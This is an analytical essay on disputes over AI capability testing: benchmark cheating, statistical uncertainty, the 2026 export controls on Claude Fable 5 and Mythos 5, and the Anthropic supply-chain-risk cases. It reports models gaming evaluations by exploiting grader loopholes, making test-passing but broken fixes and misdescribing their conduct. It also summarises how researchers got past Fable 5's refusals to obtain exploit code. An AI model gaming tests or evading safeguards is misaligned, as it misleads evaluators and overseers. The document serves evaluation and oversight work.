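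Someone has to read the transcripts to catch an agent looking up answers. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper from AISI and CAISI, suggests starting with successes that took suspiciously few steps and models that solve hard tasks while failing easier ones. A developer who obtains the agency's logs should look for the same patterns.

CAISI used an AI model to search its logs for successes that exploited loopholes, and had people confirm each one the model flagged. Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 solved two by reading a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have fixed the software. These cases added at most one percentage point to either model's score. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in at least three of them, which could raise a score by 20 percentage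 points. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. AISI has since tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its hacking tasks, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all of them tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and that, as far as they know, undetected cheating has not inflated any of these results.

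### Which side contamination helps

Leaked answers usually raise a score, so this objection suits a developer who says the government overstated its model's capabilities. The developer still has to show that the leak was large enough to matter. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) cites a finding that search agents could retrieve about 3% of benchmark questions online, and that accuracy on those questions fell by about 15% once the leak was closed. A drop of that size would lower the overall score by less than half a point.

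The number of leaked tasks needed to overturn a finding depends on how the evaluator treats them. In the invented case, the model solved 26 tasks and the threshold is 20, half the total. If the agency re-marks contaminated successes as failures, seven are enough to bring the model below half. If it drops those tasks from the test, the total shrinks too, and the developer needs thirteen. Dropping them is usually fairer, because a model that copied an answer might have been able to solve the task without it. However, this can leave the agency with too few tasks, or only the easy ones.

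METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. It detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in the same scaffold. METR (2026) gives an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The 71-hour estimate has a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If a regulator set a threshold of 40 hours, its choice of scoring rule could put the model above or below it. METR regarded none of the figures as robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. An agency whose main test is compromised could try to support its finding in the same way.

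OpenAI also dropped SWE-bench Verified because many of its tests were faulty. Experienced engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because the model hadn't used a particular function name, while others checked for features that the instructions never mentioned. That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not memorized the answers might struggle to score much above 84%. A developer who cites OpenAI's article to argue that a score is too high can expect the agency to reply that these faults lowered it.

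The agency may also reply that attackers can use the web, which is why AISI leaves internet access on in some tests. That reply fails when the agent finds a published solution to a competition puzzle, because attackers would have no such solution for a real target such as a hospital's network.

### Chance and the standard error

Even an uncontaminated test can give a different result when repeated. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement reliably and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

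Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

The usual measure of how far chance could move a pass rate is the standard error:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. Each task scores 1 or 0, so a single result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root gives the standard error, in the same units as the pass rate. For 26 successes in 40 tasks, this is √(0.65 × 0.35/40), or about 0.075, the standard error used for the earlier interval of 50% to 80%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

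The formula is valid only if the tasks are independent, and they often aren't. If the agency's 40 tasks come from ten practice networks with four tasks each, and results within a network have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5. The standard error rises to about 12 points, and the interval widens to roughly 42% to 88%. The best estimate is still 65%, but the agency can no longer say with 95% confidence that the model reaches the threshold.

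The formula also does not measure how much the score would change if the agency ran the same 40 tasks again. If the model always solves the same 26 tasks and always fails the other 14, a second run will give 26 again. If it has a 65% chance on every task, a second run could easily give 23 or 29. A single run can give 26 in both cases, so only repeated runs can distinguish them. The formula does not account for faults that affect every task in a run at once, such as a badly configured server.

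The agency's claim determines which accuracy it should calculate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions even when it is uncertain which would do better on the wider population. A finding that a model "can break into company networks" is about the wider population, so the agency needs the uncertainty interval for accuracy on that population, which is wider than the one for the benchmark alone.

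### Changed models and faulty graders

Sometimes the developer and the agency have tested slightly different models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government testing bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that companies serving the same underlying model may offer materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed the model to save computing power. Answers vary even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that is supposed to make them predictable, because of how servers group requests together. If the developer retires the model and nobody else has a copy, nobody can repeat the test exactly. A developer that retired the model after the finding would have weak grounds for objecting that the finding cannot be reproduced.

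Grading programs can also contain errors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list a scoring bug that caused METR's tasks to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 17 points on CORE-Bench when the Princeton team corrected overly strict marking. An agency can't prove that its score is right by reproducing it, because a broken grading program usually gives the same wrong answer every time.

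### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have tested models together to find out how much these details matter. What was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with a pilot test of one model, and the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part.

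The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. The same countries took part, except the United States, which is not on the list of participants. For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and a similar benchmark called Intercode. They all started with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens for each, then varied the settings. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and changing a single tool or prompt made no significant difference.

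AISI introduces these results with a lesson from the earlier exercises: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The hacking tests mostly didn't show this, although with two models and limited statistical power they could have missed moderate effects. Faults in the practice machines may have affected the results more than changes in method did. The models ran into such faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, and AISI thinks more capable models would probably have worked around them.

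Marking made a clearer difference in the other half of the exercise, which Singapore led. It tested in nine languages whether two models would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and both people and AI models marked the transcripts. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of verdicts and the other on about 28%. For example, some agents started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The human markers failed these agents for partly complying, but some AI judges passed them. The AI judges were more lenient in most languages, so the disagreements didn't cancel out, and two agencies could report different pass rates from the same transcripts.

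Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present their results cautiously in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. The exercise tested safe behavior rather than capability, but a biology test that relies on an AI judge to mark written plans has the same weakness.

### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

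CAISI published draft guidance on benchmark testing in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary, with sections on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The international network's *Best Practice* builds on that draft and is more specific about records. Its advice formally excludes tests of agents, although it says much of it applies to them. Adding what an agent test requires, an outsider would need:

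- the exact model version, the company that served it, and whether its safeguards were on
- the tasks, prompts and scaffold, and the version of the testing code
- the temperature, reasoning effort, token budget and number of attempts
- the scoring rules, including the instructions to any AI judge
- complete logs of the model's work and of the grading
- the settings that the evaluator tried and discarded

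Discarded settings matter because an evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best one has partly selected for luck. The network therefore tells evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. On a 40-task test, that leaves eight to twelve tasks for the reported result. With ten tasks and a 65% pass rate, the standard error is 15 percentage points, so an agency with a small test can't both tune its prompts properly and measure the result precisely.

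A developer won't win simply by showing that an agency departed from voluntary draft guidance. But if the agency tuned its prompts on the same tasks whose results it reported, and never explained why, the guidance would help the developer argue that the agency had overlooked an important problem.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a much shorter record, aimed mainly at developers. After reviewing 68 papers on the shortcomings of evaluation reports, they designed a card that lists each capability tested with its benchmark, score, scoring method and prompting. When they filled one in for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base from published information, they could not find the scoring method for several benchmarks, and the safety section was empty. The card would make such gaps obvious, but it has no separate place for a scaffold or token budget, so it couldn't support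 an exact re-run of an agent test. They also propose a published procedure for challenging a result, with a named team and a deadline for its reply. This would be more useful in a legal dispute, because it would help a developer get criticism to the agency before the agency makes a decision.

### Private tasks

An agency that published everything on the list above would spoil the test for the next model. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks for this reason. NIST has gone further with a program in which developers submit models for testing on hidden data. NIST's *FAQs* say it will publish the results while protecting the data. They also say that scores on the program's few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

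Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was not public and included private tasks, and models still exploited loopholes in its scoring program. The benchmark's developers later closed several loopholes in the public version, and CAISI planned to adopt their changes. Private tasks also may not stay private if the agency tests a model on its developer's servers. The developer receives the questions, and the agency has to trust the company not to keep them.

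To reduce secrecy without compromising the test, the agency can publish its code and a few sample tasks, and let an independent expert run the rest under a confidentiality agreement. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST is also working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on ways to evaluate models when the parties cannot share the data, the model or the benchmark. These options do not settle whether the law requires an agency to disclose its tasks, but a developer who turned down a confidential re-run would have a much weaker complaint about secrecy than one who was never offered it.

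## The 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, without publishing any test results, sample tasks or code. The evidence that prompted the restriction apparently came from a private report by researchers at Amazon. Commerce withdrew the restriction 18 days later, before any court reviewed that evidence.

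### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Fable 5, with its classifiers, was for the general public. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work.

Within days, the Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the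 administration then asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

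Lutnick partly relented on June 26, letting a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance of the model reaching the wrong hands, and that Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the waiver also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick did not mention any exemption for Fable 5. The government therefore brought back the less guarded model first, which makes sense if it worried that the public could get past Fable 5's safeguards.

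On June 30 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

### Whether the bypass worked

The disputed finding was about Fable 5's safeguards, and it combines three separate questions: whether Fable 5 behaved as Amazon's researchers reported, whether that behavior was unique to it, and whether the behavior was dangerous. Nobody disputes that the underlying model is very good at hacking. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

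Both sides accept that the behavior occurred. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and later trained a classifier to block it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she says the researchers asked Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers needed several manual steps to get scripts for testing whether a repair worked.

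*‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Moussouris nonetheless insisted the technique was not a jailbreak, because defenders need a model that does this work. Her objection is to the label; the researchers had still got past some safeguard, since Fable 5 refused and then complied. Anthropic explains that it deliberately has its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It says the Amazon technique falls within this "safety margin".

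The demonstration was narrower than what officials reportedly feared. Public reporting, as Mayer Brown summarizes it, described access to unrestricted abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits, but the flaws in the test were already known. Fable 5 may have remembered some of them, because discussions of known flaws in open-source code are likely to be in a model's training data. Such contamination matters a great deal to a claim that foreign spies could use the same route to find new flaws, but hardly at all to a claim that the filter let the request through.

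### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic's main technical defense was that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. It named eight of them, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

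Anthropic ran this comparison itself, while two of its most important products were off the market. Its announcement doesn't give the prompts, the scaffold or the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the weaker models searched the code unaided or somebody pointed them to the right lines. This matters because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than confirming one in a short extract.

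The result is still plausible. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter against the controls, and CyberScoop reports that they considered the findings reproducible in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi. Moussouris, a signatory, writes that they also asked the Commerce Secretary to have the analysis behind the controls re-examined. Their opinion carries some weight because they use these models every day, but it isn't a replication. A neutral tester with the Amazon report could have settled the matter cheaply by giving the same code to the same public models under stated conditions.

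Even a perfect comparison would not fully support Anthropic's conclusion that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, the task was too easy to distinguish a strong hacker from a weak one, so Amazon's test can't show whether the bypass unlocked Mythos-level hacking. An informative experiment would apply the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, but Anthropic doesn't report having run one.

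The government published no comparison of its own. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for one on June 18 in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision, the names of the participants in those evaluations, and the results for every other model Commerce had held to the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

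### Whether it was dangerous

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a milder description in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), saying Fable 5 would write "proofs of concept", small programs that show a flaw is real. Both descriptions could fit the same code, since a defender can run a proof of concept to check that a repair has worked, and an attacker can try it on unrepaired machines. The danger depends on the flaw, and Anthropic called these flaws minor and relatively simple. Supporting Sacks's description would require some account of what the code could break into, and as late as July 23 Rasser found the technical details of the claims unclear.

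Anthropic's comparison undermines the case for the export controls, because taking Fable 5 away achieves little if a foreign spy can get the same exploit from Kimi K2.7. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The comparison doesn't show that the behavior was harmless, though, since all the models that share it might be dangerous.

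The government's better argument is a prediction that a hostile intelligence service might find a broader way around the safeguards. Friendly researchers got past them within days, and the model they protected was exceptionally capable at hacking. Anthropic partly concedes this. It thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible and that somebody will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Courts usually defer to such predictions. But Commerce could have made the same prediction on the day of release, and it would have had to explain how much one narrow bypass added to it.

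### The repair and CAISI's view of the safeguards

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure doesn't cover the variations an attacker would try next. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same answer. The fix makes sense as a way to reassure the government that the filter works, but it seems unlikely to have made anyone much safer.

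Anthropic adds that researchers from CAISI tested both the old safeguards, which Amazon got past, and the new ones, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This looks seriously embarrassing for Commerce, which imposed the controls and includes CAISI, but it isn't conclusive. The statement is Anthropic's one-sentence paraphrase, with no results attached, and strong safeguards can still have a gap. Anthropic also doesn't say when CAISI tested the old safeguards. If CAISI held this view before June 12, Commerce acted against the opinion of its own testers, but if it formed the view later, Commerce may have acted reasonably on what it knew.

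Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's reported contact with the White House. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department does that work and cited CAISI.

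The withdrawal of the controls doesn't show who was right. Lutnick may have concluded that the Amazon report had never justified them, or that the danger was real but Anthropic had addressed it with a new classifier and a promise to give the government expanded early access to future models.

### Why a court might never weigh the evidence

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letters take effect without public consultation, and Kessler told the committee that, unlike license applications, they don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

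Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce barred foreign nationals of every country and never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

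Anthropic's comparison would ordinarily support a good argument under arbitrary-and-capricious review. An agency that restricts one model for something many others can do, without considering the others, has arguably overlooked an important aspect of the problem. But Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, functions exercised under the export-control statute "shall not be subject to" sections 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, with two exceptions that concern penalties. Those sections contain the duty to consult the public on new rules and the whole chapter on judicial review, including the arbitrary-and-capricious test in section 706.

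A developer in Anthropic's position therefore probably can't win by showing that Commerce weighed the test evidence badly. It could still claim that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers. The Ninth Circuit appeals court left both claims open in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), which concerned an earlier export statute with a similar exemption. The statutory claim has since become harder to make. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that a challenger making this kind of claim outside the ordinary review statutes must show that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition.

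The best argument that Commerce lacked the power to impose the controls is that using a model over the internet isn't an export. A user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote access to software as outside export controls, and a pending bill that would extend the controls to it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough, because BIS has said that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing a technology.

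None of this depends on how good Amazon's test was. The test's quality could matter under a theory that Rozenshtein discusses, in which the controlled "technology" is the dangerous output itself, such as information needed to build hacking tools. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop that output, which is the fact in dispute. A weak technical case can also help a company that alleges retaliation for its speech, because it suggests that the official reason wasn't the real one. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk.

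The only known lawsuit over the letter ended before a judge could rule on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Rasser describes the complaint as mainly a challenge to the government's authority. Legion argued that no statute allowed the order and that a power this important needs clear authorization from Congress.

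Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No court decided whether Commerce had evidence, or whether section 4821 would have made that question irrelevant.

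### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It began drafting a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column below roughly applies those criteria to the Amazon bypass.

| Criterion | A high score means | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets far beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
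| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low, on very few tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | Fairly low, since it took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or online | Uncertain, since specialists found it within days |

A shared scale would at least have made Sacks and Anthropic argue about the same things. The term "cyber weapon" concerns capability gain and ease of weaponization, while "narrow" concerns breadth. Anthropic admits that any scoring method will be imperfect and calls its proposal a work in progress. The proposal doesn't yet include a rule for combining the four scores or a total at which a government should act. Discoverability can also go from low to high overnight if somebody posts the technique online.

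A more serious problem with capability gain is that the scale measures it against whatever other tools exist. As every company's models improve, a jailbreak that helps criminals just as much as before will score lower. This suits developers, who are drafting the scale, but a government worried about the total amount of hacking would find the score a poor guide. It would also want an absolute measure, such as the kinds of network an attacker could break into with the jailbroken model's help.

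### Written findings before lasting restrictions

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organization, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release, bring in outside evaluators and put its findings in writing. If there were a credible and acute threat, it could conduct a 72-hour emergency review and then order temporary measures. Independent experts would have to validate the threat, and the order would lapse unless the agency issued a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and courts could review the result.

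The remedies would depend on the severity of the threat. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, while the agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. Anthropic's new classifier is roughly what Rasser would prescribe for a narrow jailbreak, and the company could probably have trained it without a worldwide shutdown. The provision for court review may matter even more to a developer. If Congress wrote it clearly enough, a challenger could dispute the evidence itself, which section 4821 now probably prevents.

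Rasser acknowledges that funding is an obstacle. He puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and cites an estimate that a properly equipped office would need $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. He defends the 72-hour deadline by saying that the agency would check one specific claim against results it already had from its pre-release review. This defense is weaker for models the agency has never tested, such as foreign ones. The automatic lapse is also a risk, because technically difficult cases are the most likely to overrun a deadline, and some of them will involve dangerous models.

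A written finding is also useful only if it answers a question that matters to the decision. An emergency review in June could quickly have confirmed that the Amazon technique worked, but hardly anybody denied that. To choose between a patch and a shutdown, the agency would also have needed to know whether the technique worked on harder tasks, which Amazon's test had not measured.

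## Two courts on the same technical claim about Claude

No judge weighed the evidence behind the export controls, but in 2026 two federal courts ruled on a different technical claim about Anthropic's models. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) said Anthropic might alter or disable Claude while the military was using it, and excluded the company as a "supply chain risk". A court in California set that decision aside in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one in September.

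The rulings are relevant because in both cases the government relied on a technical premise about a frontier AI model, and the developer said the premise was wrong. They are only an indirect guide to a dispute about elicitation, because neither case concerned a capability test.

### One quarrel and two designations

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

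The formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, lets an agency head exclude risky information technology, and challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

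### How the government's claim changed

The technical case against Anthropic came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), his four-page memorandum of March 2 contained the government's entire rationale. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior during a military operation, if it thought the department had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that a new version could contain flaws that were hard to detect. He didn't explain how Anthropic would reach a model running on the department's own systems.

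Anthropic replied with sworn declarations from two executives. They said that once the company has delivered a model for military use, it can't see the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The model doesn't change by itself, and to update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

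Instead, the government changed its argument. On March 17, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. In their final briefs, government lawyers wrote that the danger was a "poisoned" new version and that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern." They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

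### Why the California judge found the designation arbitrary

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled on August 27. Applying *State Farm*, she found the department's reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence. She also found that Hegseth had probably overlooked an important aspect of the problem. The statute required him to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but he repeated that phrase in several documents without discussing any alternative, such as removing Claude through ordinary purchasing rules.

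Much of Lin's analysis is about pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it didn't match the evidence of how officials had made the decision. Lin saw a similar mismatch. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The only earlier document, a contractor's report on Anthropic, contained no evidence of the supposed risks. The government pointed out that in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) the Supreme Court had let an agency head start with a preferred outcome, but that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering.

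Lin treated the department's shift from alleging mid-operation interference to alleging poisoned updates as further evidence against it. She reasoned that if Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, that would presumably be central to the government's case, yet the claim had disappeared within a week. She also noted that Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the designation saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal, although she said her conclusion didn't depend on the email.

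A developer shouldn't expect the same result just from showing that the government made a technical mistake. The government had given up its main claim, so Lin never had to choose between rival experts, a kind of dispute agencies normally win. If the department had produced an engineer's report describing a plausible route into deployed models, and Anthropic's engineers had only disagreed with it, she might well have deferred to the department. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and gone beyond the statute. Any of these holdings could have defeated the designation even if she hadn't found it arbitrary.

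The government asked for extra deference, arguing that predictions about supply chain risk were within its special expertise. Lin answered that even the greatest deference couldn't help, because nobody had given an articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of covert sabotage. The government's concession about other AI models also hurt its case, because if many suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, that doesn't explain why the department singled out one of them. Anthropic's argument that weaker models could match the Fable 5 exploit was similar, but in Lin's case the government had conceded the comparison.

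Lin also considered a declaration about Anthropic's technology that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, wrote after the designation. The declaration was outside the administrative record, but courts can admit an explanation of technical background when the record lacks one. Lin said she was not using the declaration to judge whether the decision was correct and would have reached the same result without it. By analogy, a developer might be able to submit an engineer's explanation of how a scaffold works, but probably not results from rerunning the agency's test.

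Her due process ruling may be more useful to developers. She held that the department should have first given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, because its assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" that the company could easily have corrected. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that had tested the wrong version of a model or used a broken scoring program. It would matter less in a dispute over whether ten attempts are realistic, since the agency might consider the developer's response and still disagree.

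The government asked for remand without vacatur if it lost. Lin refused and held that Anthropic was entitled to vacatur and a permanent injunction. The errors were substantive, and the government could not show any harm from her earlier preliminary injunction, which had blocked the designation for five months. She distinguished a D.C. Circuit case from earlier that month. That court had found only procedural errors in the department's labeling of Hesai, a laser sensor company, as a "Chinese military company", and had left the label in force.

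### What the D.C. Circuit accepted

The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once blocked a government user's request. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the department uncertain whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

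These reasons concern what Anthropic does to a model before delivery and what it allows in its contracts, so none of them depends on the company having a back door. Anthropic could hardly deny that it shapes its models. For example, it trains Claude to refuse to help make biological weapons and to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles.

The judges had shown the same interest at oral argument in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao calling it a "fundamental black box". Courthouse News reports that Katsas also asked why Anthropic couldn't build its ban on autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer replied that this wasn't currently possible, because Claude would need information about whether a human was involved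 in the decision. If the lawyer was right, the ban existed only in the contract, and Claude could not have enforced it.

The evidence about refusals also looks thinner in the California case. The incident the government kept citing there took place in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military has its own version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software can't block anything. Refusals by the commercial version are therefore weak evidence about Claude Gov, though they have some value if Anthropic trains similar principles into both.

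Testing could have settled much of this. The department already tries each new model on prompts that imitate the model's planned uses, so it could have counted how often Claude Gov refused lawful military tasks. But the administrative record in California didn't discuss that testing or explain why it would be inadequate. Such a count would reveal a good deal about whether Claude performs as needed but little about sabotage, since a model trained to misbehave only on a rare trigger could pass.

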